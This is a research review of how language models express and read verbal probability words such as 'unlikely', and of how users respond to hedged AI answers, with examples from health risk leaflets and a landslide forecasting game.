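Petridis and colleagues let models choose their own words in what they call a roundtrip test. In one prompt, the model gets a number from 0 to 100 and gives a word or short phrase for that probability. In a separate prompt, it gets its own phrase back and gives a number for it. If it gets 20, answers "unlikely", and later gives 25 for "unlikely", the roundtrip error for that trial is 5 points. The researchers ran 150 trials on each of 19 models.

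The average error ranged from 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 to 27.7 for Llama3-8B. A model that ignored the number, always answered "equally likely" and read that as 50 would have an average error of 25, because numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100 are on average 25 points from 50. Four models did worse than this: Qwen-14B, GPT-5.4-nano, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B.

A model that uses only a few different values cannot avoid some error. If it has k values spaced evenly along the scale, each covers 100/k points, and the average distance to the nearest value is a quarter of that, or 25/k. GPT-5.4 gave nine different values in the whole test, so its error could not have been below about 2.8 points. Its actual error was 5.0 points, which was closer to its minimum than any other model's error was to its own.

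Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same company:

| Family | Larger model | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5: 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini: 9.0; GPT-5.4-nano: 26.8 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o: 7.1 | GPT-4o-mini: 12.8 |
| Claude 4.5 | Opus: 6.6 | Sonnet: 6.0; Haiku: 15.0 |
| Gemma4 | 26B: 7.6 | 8B: 20.7 |

The exception is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did slightly better than the larger Opus. Each family has only two or three models, and they may differ in training as well as size.

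The roundtrip error depends on both writing and reading, so a model can have a large error because it misreads a word it chose well. The researchers also counted how many different phrases a model gave for the same number. GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same phrase almost every time, while Gemma4 8B typically gave about three different phrases in five tries. This count doesn't measure how much the phrases differ in meaning, so switching from "very unlikely" to "highly unlikely" counts as much as switching to "likely".

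GPT-5.4-nano was about average on this measure, so Petridis and colleagues attributed its large error to the reading step. They had already seen the model confuse the two ends of the scale when asked to explain what "impossible" means. Their explanation is plausible, but the measure doesn't rule out errors in word choice, because a model can choose the same wrong word every time.

For the best models, roundtrip error is almost small enough to justify using reading data to predict what they mean when they write. The number they read back is usually within a few points of the one they started from, but the suspected mismatch between what models mean and what people understand is just as small. Models read the four words that Petridis and colleagues compared about 4.5 points higher than people did, and GPT-5.5's average roundtrip error is also 4.5 points. The published error also doesn't show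 whether the number read back was higher or lower than the original. If GPT-5.5 typically writes "unlikely" for 20% and reads it back as 25%, a user who takes it to mean 20% has understood correctly.

Petridis and colleagues don't report errors separately for low numbers, where a few points can matter most. Mistaking 1% for 6% makes a harm look six times as common, while mistaking 50% for 55% rarely changes a decision. The test used only 26 different numbers between 0 and 100, so probably only two or three were below 10. The prompt also gave "likely", "almost certain" and "unlikely" as examples of suitable answers. Since "unlikely" was the only low-likelihood example and is a negative word, the test can't show whether models would choose a negative word unprompted.

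### An event and its opposite

If a model describes an event as likely, it should describe the opposite as unlikely. To test this, Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the heights of 20 specimens and asked it to complete a sentence about whether the next one would be below 99, using one of five phrases from "is almost certainly" to "is almost certainly not". In a separate prompt, they gave it the same list and asked about a height above 99.

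The researchers called this pair-wise consistency and tested it on 180 such pairs. GPT-4 passed if it answered "likely" for one event and "unlikely" for the other, "maybe" for both, or "almost certainly" for one and "almost certainly not" for the other. It did not matter which event got which answer, so GPT-4 could also pass by getting both answers backwards.

GPT-4 did better than chance but fell well short of perfect. It did better with five phrases than with three ("likely", "maybe" and "unlikely"), even though random guessing would pass less often with five (one time in five) than with three (one in three). Tang and colleagues suggest that the three phrases may have been harder for the model to tell apart.

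Part of the shortfall may come from the words themselves, because their assigned ranges aren't symmetrical around 50%. For another score, the researchers gave each phrase a fixed range, with 41–61% for "maybe" and 13–41% for "unlikely". In their example, 12 of the 20 heights were below 99 and 8 were above, so the right answers are "maybe" for below 99 (60%) and "unlikely" for above 99 (40%). But that pair fails the test of pair-wise consistency, so no model could get full marks on both scores for this example.

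Another of their scores measured whether GPT-4's words moved in the right direction as the event became more or less probable. GPT-4 scored almost perfectly, but mainly by giving the same word each time, which the score allowed. When the researchers required the word to change whenever the data called for it, GPT-4's performance dropped steeply. DeepSeek-R1-7B had also seemed consistent because it repeated one word.

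The pair-wise test comes closer than any other to checking a complement restatement in a model's own writing. Tang and colleagues don't report how often the "unlikely" half of a pair was the wrong one, but they could work it out from their 360 prompts, since each has a known answer.

### Hedges on a model's own answers

The remaining studies examine how models hedge their answers to questions. Duan and colleagues used 300 questions from each dataset to fit their accuracy-based values, but their three published tables don't include "unlikely", "improbable", "doubtful" or "small chance".

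The phrases closest to low-likelihood words are negative hedges about the model's own certainty. For GPT-3.5, the fitted value for "not completely confident" was 76% on science questions and 0.3% on medical questions. The value for "not certain" was 96% on science questions, while people put the phrase at 40%. The value for "not definite" was 99.9% on medical questions.

Duan and colleagues don't report how many answers contained each phrase, so these values could be based on very few answers. (The counts in their paper, such as 1,752 for "unlikely", are numbers of human ratings.) For GPT-4o, eight phrases as different as "because", "typically" and "very likely" have exactly the same value, 35.5%, which would be a strange coincidence if each value were based on many answers.

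"Unlikely" is probably missing because models seldom apply it to an answer they are giving. A model whose best answer is Paris might write "probably Paris" or "I'm not sure, but I think it's Paris", but it has no reason to write "it is unlikely to be Paris", even if it has little confidence.

Even if the word did appear, the method could assign it the wrong value. A model might write "an infection is unlikely, so the cause is probably an allergy". If the final answer, an allergy, is correct, the method counts that success toward every hedge in the response, including "unlikely". The fitted value for "unlikely" would then rise each time the model correctly ruled something out, even though the word expresses a low probability.

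Duan and colleagues smooth the values across similar phrases, measuring similarity by shared sequences of three units. If the units are letters, as seems likely for single words, "likely" and "unlikely" share four of the six distinct sequences they contain. The method would then treat "unlikely" as similar to its opposite but unrelated to "improbable". The smoothing is weak, so this would matter mainly for rare words.

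*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence that "unlikely" is rare in this role. The researchers asked models to write the same answer at several levels of confidence. In their published sample, none of the ten sentences for the lowest level at which the model still gives an answer contains "unlikely". They use wordings such as "possibly", "maybe", "there's a chance" and "I'm not certain, but it might have been".

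In one test, ten models answered hard factual questions without being asked to hedge, and the wording of their answers was a poor guide to accuracy. The average gap between the confidence an answer expressed and the share of such answers that were right ranged from 30 to 73 percentage points. Instructions to hedge when unsure narrowed the gap for all ten, though only slightly for GPT-5. The gap may be larger on hard factual questions than on other tasks. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models estimate their uncertainty better on reasoning tasks than on tasks that depend on knowledge.

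A model could still use hedges consistently in its own way, even if people would misread them. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. To estimate how confident a model was in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and calculated the share of new answers that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged these estimates separately for each hedge the model used.

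For new questions from the same set, a hedge's average typically differed by 8 to 16 points from the model's confidence in a sentence containing that hedge. For questions from a different set, the difference was 12 to 29 points. So "probably" in an answer about medicine may reflect a different level of confidence from "probably" in an answer about history.

Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across different sets of questions, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models distinguish hedging from not hedging much more reliably than they distinguish one hedge from another. The main results combine positive and negative hedges, so they don't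 show whether models rank the negative ones less consistently.

### What is missing for negative phrases

No study has reported whether models choose "unlikely" for risks of about 20% as consistently as they choose "likely" for chances of about 80%. Some of the data needed already exist. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues could compare their predictions of 15% with those of 85%, and Petridis and colleagues could report their roundtrip errors separately for values below and above 50.

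Those comparisons would use mirror pairs, so the low probability, rather than the negative word, could still explain any difference. There are no data to reanalyse for matched pairs, because none of these experiments offered a model both "unlikely" and "a small chance" for the same risk and recorded which it chose. People choose between such phrases partly based on whether the probability is higher or lower than an earlier estimate. It is unknown whether models do the same, or whether different models use "unlikely" for the same risks.

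## How do users respond when a model hedges?

People rely less on a model's answer when the model says "I'm not sure", and in some experiments this helped them avoid the model's mistakes. But the main user studies all concern hedges about whether an answer is correct, and none compares a negative hedge with a positive one of the same probability. We therefore still have to infer how users read "this is unlikely to cause harm" from a chatbot largely from research on human speakers.

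### Medical questions with and without "I'm not sure"

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large experiment in which 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Few people could answer these from memory, but participants could look things up. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. The researchers adapted these answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing.

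One group saw the answers without hedges. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The rest of the text was identical. A fourth group saw no AI answers, so its "agreement" is how often people reached the AI's answer on their own.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
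|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 81% | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| First-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| Impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 89% | 40% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% | 78% | 65% |

Only the first-person hedges reliably changed agreement and overall accuracy. Even with those hedges, people using the AI did much worse than people without it on the questions the AI got wrong. The last two columns come from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance.

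Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones, but the two groups differed little on hedged answers. When a hedged answer was wrong, 52% of people in the first-person group still answered correctly, against 48% in the impersonal group. The gap was larger when a wrong answer had no hedge, at 44% against 33%. Sometimes seeing "I'm not sure" may have made people more careful with all the system's answers. The researchers did not test this explanation, and with fewer than 100 people in each group, the larger gap could be due to chance.

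The first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system. On a five-point scale, willingness averaged 2.91 among people who saw these hedges, 3.25 among those who saw no hedges and 3.36 among those who saw impersonal hedges.

### When does lower reliance help?

Kim and colleagues measured reliance by how often people agreed with an AI's answers to medical questions. They needed a comparison group because people often reach the same answer by themselves. People who saw unhedged answers agreed with the AI about 22 percentage points more often than people who saw no AI answers, and first-person hedges removed about a quarter of that difference. Other researchers ask for an answer before and after the advice and measure how much it changes. That method suits questions on which people already have an opinion, and these medical questions were too obscure for that.

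People's own accounts of what they relied on are less dependable. Between 64% and 72% of participants who saw AI answers said they had based their answer on their own reading of the linked sources, but only 31% to 35% clicked a link. Some may have counted reading the titles as reading the sources.

None of these measures shows by itself whether a hedge did any good. If the answer is wrong, a user who rejects it avoids an error, but if the answer is right, the same caution can create one. The results for the impersonal hedge illustrate the trade-off. When the AI was right, the hedge lowered the share of people who answered correctly from 94.8% to 83.1%. When the AI was wrong, it raised the share from 32.8% to 48.0%. Suppose a system hedges all of its answers to 100 questions and people react in the same way:

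| Questions the system gets right | Questions the user gets right without hedges | Questions the user gets right with hedges |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64 | 66 |
| 90 | 89 | 80 |

The hedge gains 15.2 points on each wrong answer and loses 11.7 on each right one, so it helps only if fewer than about 57% of the hedged answers are right (15.2 / (15.2 + 11.7)). For the first-person hedge, which lost fewer points when the AI was right, the limit is roughly 70%.

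Selective hedging can still help users of an accurate system, but the benefit is smaller. If the system that gets 90 questions right hedged only its ten wrong answers, the user would get one or two more questions right. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they rarely are in medicine.

Hedges about events need a different measure. Suppose a chatbot says that a drug is unlikely to cause a rash, and a user takes it and gets one. If the true risk was 10% and the user understood it as 10%, the user did not rely on the chatbot too much. To find out whether the hedge conveyed the risk accurately, a researcher would have to ask what risk the user had in mind and compare it with the true risk.

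### What models know and what users think they know

A model can have usable information about its reliability that its normal wording doesn't convey. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap with 301 people in the United States. Participants read a model's answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to its possible outputs.

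One of their measures is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

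In a second experiment, the models had to say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People's confidence rose as the models expressed more certainty. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the wording had matched the model's internal confidence. People's scores on these rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. This was a simulation, because no participant used a system that chose its hedges this way. The researchers also picked the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" using the same data, but the improvement doesn't seem to depend on that choice. For GPT-3.5, one of the models, the score averaged 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried, compared with 0.59 for the ordinary explanations.

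The better wording did not make participants' answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little when someone has no better alternative. Kim's participants could search the web, which may be why hedges improved their accuracy.

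The researchers asked the models in this experiment to explain why they were "not sure", so the hedges often came with reasons to doubt the answer. One explanation of a physics question warned that two carts might not be moving in the same direction. Another began by doubting answer A and ended by choosing D. People do something similar when they complete a sentence containing "unlikely". Some of the drop in users' confidence could therefore come from the reasons rather than the hedge itself. Steyvers and colleagues also tested answers that contained only the hedge, which avoids this problem.

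To check whether participants agreed with one another, they also averaged each person's ratings for each of the nine combinations of wording and length, then correlated these averages between people. The mean correlation was about 0.55 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.34 for trivia. People agreed moderately about which wordings deserved more confidence, but the correlations don't show whether they agreed less about "not sure" than about "sure".

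### Is a moderate hedge best?

In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with simulated help from a language model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, whether or not the model was accurate.

Higher trust in an inaccurate model isn't obviously a benefit, even if players also performed better. If developers took this result as a reason to make every answer sound moderately unsure, users could no longer tell doubtful answers from reliable ones.

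A more recent experiment, in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), separates sounding unsure from being informative. Its 210 participants read messages between a Helper, who gave instructions for solving a puzzle, and a Worker, who placed the pieces. They then judged whether the Worker had placed a piece correctly. In this table, "discrimination" is the average rating for correct placements minus the average for wrong ones.

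| Worker's messages | Perceived chance of being correct (0–100) | Apparent confidence (0–100) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 77.6 | 85.5 | −0.1 |
| Described | 67.3 | 85.7 | 16.8 |
| Hedged | 56.1 | 58.5 | 27.7 |
| Self-hedged | 61.5 | 56.6 | 8.8 |

In another condition, participants who could see the puzzle board scored 26.6 for discrimination. People who read the hedged messages did about as well.

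The self-hedged messages sounded just as unsure as the hedged ones but were much less useful for spotting errors, so lower apparent confidence can't explain the benefit. Much of that benefit probably came from the detail in the messages, since describing the move without hedging already raised discrimination to 16.8. The self-hedged condition was exploratory and had only 42 participants.

Participants may still have been too trusting. The Worker placed only 36% of the pieces correctly in these puzzles, but people who read the hedged messages rated it 56 out of 100 on average. If the moves they judged were typical, the hedges should have lowered their ratings further.

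### Confident wording in four languages

How much people rely on an answer depends heavily on its opening phrase. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested this with trivia questions in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). They found that 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I am sure it's". The published percentages are nearly all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little.

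*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) extended this task to French, German and Japanese. For each language, 45 bilingual participants saw half of the questions in English and half in the other language. In a typical item, they saw a question about the capital of Kiribati and the beginning of an answer, such as "I think it's", then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

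The researchers multiplied how often people relied on confidently worded answers by how often such answers were wrong. They call the product the overreliance risk. These are the figures for GPT-4o:

| Language | People relied on confident wording | Confidently worded answers that were wrong | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
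| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

Multiplying the two assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. That assumption is reasonable here because participants saw only the beginning of each answer.

GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but this may not have protected Japanese users. People relied more on Japanese answers than on English ones however strongly the answers were worded, even when they were hedged. A developer who translated English hedges into Japanese could therefore overestimate how cautious they would make people.

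The comparison of risks covers only confidently worded answers and doesn't account for how often the model gives them. GPT-4o used strong wording in 42% of its English answers. In Japanese the share was at most 41%, since 59% of the answers had weak wording. If the Japanese share was below about 27%, a user would meet fewer misleading confident answers per question in Japanese than in English, even though the table shows a higher figure for Japanese. The models also hedged because the researchers had asked them to. They rarely express confidence or doubt unprompted, and people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on confident ones.

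Rathi and colleagues also had three people per language rate how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded. The raters mostly agreed on which phrases were weak and disagreed most about whether a phrase was moderate or strong. This is the opposite of what we would expect if expressions of doubt were generally harder to interpret than expressions of confidence. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers had chosen raters whose judgments matched their own, and the weak phrases included positively worded ones such as "I think".

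### Answers instead of harms

All of these studies concern hedges about answers, and none varied directionality while holding probability fixed. Kim and colleagues compared negative hedges with no hedge. Steyvers and colleagues compared "not sure" with "sure", which differ in both direction and the degree of confidence they express. The experiments on Codenames and on different languages grouped phrases by strength, and the puzzle experiment compared hedged messages with unhedged ones.

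The phrase list in *Relying on the Unreliable* comes closest to a matched pair. None of the participants relied on "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", while 68% relied on "I'm fairly sure it's". The gap could reflect negative versus positive wording, since someone could use "not completely sure" and "fairly sure" for the same level of confidence, but the negative phrase also contains "maybe", which weakens it further. The percentages measure only reliance, so readers may have taken the two phrases to mean quite different probabilities.

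Research in 2026 has mostly measured the same outcomes. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, studied how the level of detail at which a system displays uncertainty affects whether people verify its answers. *U-Lens* (2026) reviews earlier work and lists effects on trust, confidence, perceived accuracy, reliance, agreement, decisions and task performance, but not on how probable a harm seems to the user.

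A user could easily trust a hedged answer and still misunderstand it. For example, if a chatbot calls a side effect unlikely and means a 10% risk, a user might fully trust the chatbot but think the risk is 35%. By the usual measures, this user would still count as relying on the answer.

The two kinds of hedge may also affect a speaker's reputation differently. Psychologists found that people think less of a human adviser who is "not sure", but don't mind one who gives a probability or calls one outcome more likely than another. If the same is true of chatbots, "a rash is unlikely" may not reduce trust in the way Kim and colleagues found that "I'm not sure" did.

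### Does it matter whether a person or a model wrote the hedge?

There is little direct evidence on how users respond when a model hedges. Researchers have asked students to rate the value of probability phrases about share prices from an AI and from human experts, but these ratings don't measure what probability the students thought the phrases conveyed.

Hedges may work differently when the speaker is an AI, but the evidence is indirect. Kim and colleagues cite a marketing study by Oba and Berger (2022), which found first-person hedges ("I feel like") more persuasive than impersonal ones ("It feels like"). In the medical experiment, first-person hedges if anything made people agree with the AI less than impersonal ones did. Kim and colleagues suggest that the first person draws readers in, which would strengthen a warning as well as a claim. The difference between the studies may then come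 from the wording and have nothing to do with AI, because "I feel like" offers an opinion while the medical experiment's "I'm not sure" casts doubt on one.

People seemed to distinguish between a system that lacks knowledge and a question that has no clear answer. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of those who saw "I'm not sure" cited the system's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw "It's not clear". The second group more often cited conflicting information or a hard question.

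A few participants thought the system hedged to avoid liability or seem more human, or because its makers had programmed it to add a caveat to medical advice. Someone who believes any of these explanations has little reason to treat the hedge as information about the answer.

Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that people's usual defences against being misled work less well with language models. People can often judge why a human speaker is hedging, for example to be polite to a manager or to protect a reputation. With a model, they can assess the text but not the reasoning or intention behind it. Experience may not help much either, because Ulmer and colleagues found that the hedging of five commercial models varied a great deal with the subject and the conversation.

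### Which findings about "unlikely" carry over to chatbots?

Findings that don't depend on who is speaking are the safest to apply to chatbots. Participants in Kucharski's quiz put numbers on phrases with no speaker, and Belem and colleagues told their participants only the speaker's first name. If those readers disagree about "unlikely" or miss its prefix, readers of a chatbot's text probably will too. The findings on directionality probably apply as well, since the flood sentences named no speaker.

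The event being described should also affect how users interpret a hedge. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare. This effect depends on what readers know about the event.

Other effects depend on readers' beliefs about the speaker. Ulmer and colleagues describe research in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. This is probably because people expect speakers to soften bad news, so they adjust their estimate upwards. Readers who think a chatbot doesn't soften bad news would infer a smaller risk from the same sentence, while those who think its developers trained it to be gentle might adjust as much as they would for a doctor.

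Juanchich and colleagues found that "unlikely" in scientists' forecasts gave people the impression that experts disagreed. That impression could also change when the forecast comes from a chatbot, which doesn't have colleagues who might disagree, as a scientist does. A user might still assume that the chatbot is summarising a dispute among its sources.

The sense that "unlikely" corrects a higher estimate may carry over better to chatbots, because the user often supplies that estimate. If someone asks "Will this plant poison my cat?" and the chatbot replies that poisoning is unlikely, the reply naturally reads as denying the worry, whoever wrote it, whereas "there is a small chance" would partly confirm it. Whether users then infer that they needn't act probably depends on whether they think the chatbot chose its words to advise them.

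A search for user studies of model hedging, and for studies comparing AI with human speakers, found none that tested two versions of a model's text on people, one calling a harm "unlikely" and the other saying there was "a small chance" of it.

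## What does "unlikely to cause harm" do in a safety warning?

"Unlikely to cause harm" can lead people to skip a precaution they need or to take one they don't. In a small computer game, players evacuated less often when landslide forecasts used negative phrases such as "unlikely" instead of positive ones such as "a small probability". In trials of drug leaflets, people who read words such as "rare" thought side effects were far more likely than people who read the equivalent numbers did. These results are compatible because the game compared two kinds of wording for risks of 1% to 66%, while the leaflet trials compared words with numbers, often for much smaller risks. Which error a warning causes depends on how large the risk is and how burdensome the precaution is.

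### One decision, two opposite errors

Suppose a user asks an AI system whether a command might delete some files. Making a backup first takes 20 units of time and trouble, and losing the files causes 100. (The figures in this example are illustrative.) If the probability of losing the files is p, the expected loss without a backup is 100 × p, so the backup is worth making when p is above 20%.

The model estimates a 25% risk and writes that the command is "unlikely to cause harm". The user reads this as an 18% risk and doesn't make a backup. The expected loss is 25 units without a backup and 20 with one, so the misreading raises the user's expected loss by 5 units.

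Now suppose the user takes "unlikely" to mean 29% and a backup costs 27 units. The user makes the backup, spending 27 units to avoid an expected loss of 25. This time the misreading leads to a needless precaution and a net loss of 2 units.

Both readings are realistic. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) pooled six studies of "unlikely" in health and found an average interpretation of 17.7%, while the readers of intelligence forecasts in Wintle's study averaged 29%. It isn't clear which error is more common with AI systems, partly because the gap between models and people depends on which readers the models are compared with.

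A misreading changes the decision only if the break-even risk lies between the risk the writer meant and the risk the reader understood. The average loss from the wrong decision is then the size of the harm multiplied by the difference between the true risk and the break-even risk, which in the first case is 100 × (0.25 − 0.20) = 5. This loss cannot exceed the harm multiplied by the difference between the meant and understood risks, which here is 100 × (0.25 − 0.18) = 7.

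Disagreement among readers can matter more than a small average error. If readings of "unlikely" followed a beta distribution with the average and spread that Wintle and colleagues found (29% and 20.7 points), about 40% of readers would put the risk below 20%. The average reader would slightly overestimate the model's 25%, but those 40% would skip a backup worth making.

### Words for very small risks

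Most experiments on "unlikely" concern risks of roughly 5% to 33%. Serious side effects of a medicine may occur in fewer than one in 1,000 people, and drug leaflets in the European Union have used a separate set of words for risks this small. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) gives the definitions from a 1998 European Commission guideline. The table compares these definitions with the average interpretations that Andreadis and colleagues calculated for members of the public.

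| Word | Official frequency | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 | 60% |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 59% |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 18% |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Very rare | Less than 1 in 10,000 | No pooled figure |

People's average estimate for a "rare" side effect is at least 100 times the official frequency. Individual estimates ranged from 0% to 80% for "rare" and from 10% to 100% for "common", so one person could think a "rare" side effect is more likely than another person thinks a "common" one is.

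The EU words also conflict with the scales for "unlikely". A side effect that 20% of patients get is "very common" on a leaflet, but the IPCC would call an event with the same probability "unlikely". The general scales give little detail about risks below 1%. The lowest category covers 0–1% in both the IPCC's scale ("exceptionally unlikely") and the European Food Safety Authority's scale ("almost impossible"), which Teigen reproduces. Either phrase could describe a reaction that affects 10,000 of every million patients or only one.

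Even "very unlikely" can overstate the risk of a rare harm. According to *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* (2024), a review of medical studies, people take it to mean about 10%, with a range of 5% to 15%. Büchter and colleagues cite a survey in general practice in which the lowest estimates were 7.5% for "rarely" and 9.9% for "almost never". They suggest that there may be no words suited to rare side effects.

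An error of a few percentage points can be very large at this scale. Suppose a harm costs 100,000 units and a precaution costs 5,000, so the precaution is worth taking above a 5% risk. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 100. A reader who takes "rare" to mean 10% expects a loss of 10,000 and spends 5,000 on the precaution, wasting 4,900.

For these reasons, findings about "unlikely" floods or stock prices may not apply to very rare harms. *Verbal Descriptions Accompanying Numeric Information About the Risk* tested side effects that occur in 1 to 10 of every 1,000 people. But its small group of Polish-speaking participants saw a verbal label beside a number, so the results don't show how people would understand the words alone.

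### Words and numbers on drug leaflets

Büchter and colleagues combined ten randomised trials in which people read short leaflets about a drug. Some leaflets gave the frequency of side effects in the EU's words and others gave it in numbers. The table shows how people given the words differed from those given the numbers.

| Word | Perceived probability of the side effect | Willingness to take the drug (6-point scale) |
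|---|---|---|
| Very common | 31.5 percentage points higher | 1.45 points lower |
| Common | 35.4 percentage points higher | 0.90 points lower |
| Uncommon | 11.2 percentage points higher | No pooled result |
| Rare | 10.1 percentage points higher | 0.39 points lower |

People who read words were also less satisfied with the information, by about half a point on the same kind of scale. But people who saw a number still often got the probability wrong, usually by overestimating it. Depending on the trial, only 9% to 50% of them gave the correct probability afterwards.

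Each of these trials compared an EU word with a number from its official range, so the results depend on how the Commission defined the words and don't show that words always exaggerate risk. If the guideline had reserved "common" for side effects that affect about 59% of patients, most of the gap for that word would probably have disappeared. But redefining words would not close the gap for the rarest side effects, because people take even "rare" and "almost never" to mean risks of several per cent.

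The trials have other limits. Two groups of British researchers carried out all ten, and most participants imagined taking the drug. They answered immediately after reading the leaflet, and nobody checked whether patients later took or refused a real medicine.

Later reviews mostly agree with the main finding. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* (2020) found eight studies comparing words with numbers. Words were linked to greater expectations of side effects in five of them, two had mixed results and one found no link. Andreadis and colleagues report that in two studies with 1,053 participants in total, an average of 70% gave an EU word a number outside its official range. Nearly all of the 1,053 participants came from one 2017 survey. Mistakes were more frequent for words that describe rarer events.

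The average reading of "unlikely" is fairly stable from one group to another, but individual readings vary too much for a writer to predict what one patient will think. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* lists "unlikely" among five terms that people interpret reliably, at about 20% with a range of 10% to 30%. Andreadis and colleagues call interpretations of verbal probabilities extremely variable, and report individual answers for "unlikely" from 0% to 85%. But the averages from the studies they reviewed ran only from 13% to 27%, which is within the first review's range.

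None of the ten leaflet trials tested "unlikely". People take it to mean a higher probability than "rare", so a chatbot that calls a 1-in-1,000 reaction "unlikely" could make it seem more probable than a leaflet that calls it "rare". But "unlikely" also directs attention to the reaction not happening, which could reassure people despite the higher probability. Researchers would have to compare the two words in otherwise identical leaflets to find out which effect is stronger.

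### Does a more serious harm change the reading?

The studies that Andreadis and colleagues pooled suggest that people interpret a word as a slightly lower probability when the side effect is severe. On average, people took "rare" to mean 10.1% for a severe effect and 14.1% for a mild one, and "common" to mean 43.1% and 50.5%, respectively. Each average comes from only three studies. The difference for "rare" could easily be due to chance, while the difference for "common" is less likely to be.

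One plausible reason is that people expect severe side effects to be rarer than mild ones, so they take "common" to mean a lower frequency for liver failure than for a headache.

Politeness can have the opposite effect. Teigen describes doctors who soften bad news by saying a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it "probably" is. Patients often recognise the understatement and adjust their estimate upwards, but those who take the doctor literally will underestimate the danger. People who write leaflets have less reason to be tactful than doctors do, which may be why the leaflet studies don't show this upward adjustment.

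Severity also affects how large a stated number seems. In two studies, people judged probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 for 30 hazards, half of which could cause a catastrophe. They rated the same probability as larger when a catastrophe was possible. Because the probabilities were given as numbers, vague wording can't be the only cause of the effect.

A more serious harm justifies more caution even if its probability stays the same. If losing the files costs 1,000 units instead of 100 and a backup costs 20, the backup is worth making when the risk is above 2% instead of 20%. Someone who also raises the probability because the loss is serious counts the severity twice. That wouldn't change the decision here, since 18%, 25% and 29% are all far above 2%. But if the true risk was 25%, a user who skipped the backup because they took "unlikely" to mean "it won't happen" would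 lose an average of 230 units more than if they had made it.

### The landslide game

The most direct evidence that "unlikely" can discourage precautions comes from the landslide game in Juanchich and colleagues' 2020 study, which they cite again in their 2025 paper. The game compared "unlikely" with "a small probability". It also compared three other pairs, ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" and "an exceptionally small probability" to phrases for roughly even odds.

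The 55 players took the role of a landslide expert. Each saw all eight forecasts six times, decided whether to evacuate people, and then learned whether a landslide had happened. The probability of a landslide was 1%, 10%, 33% or 66%, the top of the IPCC's range for each negative phrase. Players won or lost these points:

| | Landslide | No landslide |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | +20 | −5 |
| Stay | −50 | 0 |

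If the probability of a landslide is p, evacuating earns an average of 20p − 5(1 − p) points, or 25p − 5. Staying loses an average of 50p points. Evacuating is therefore better when p is above about 6.7%, as it is in every forecast in the game except those for a 1% risk.

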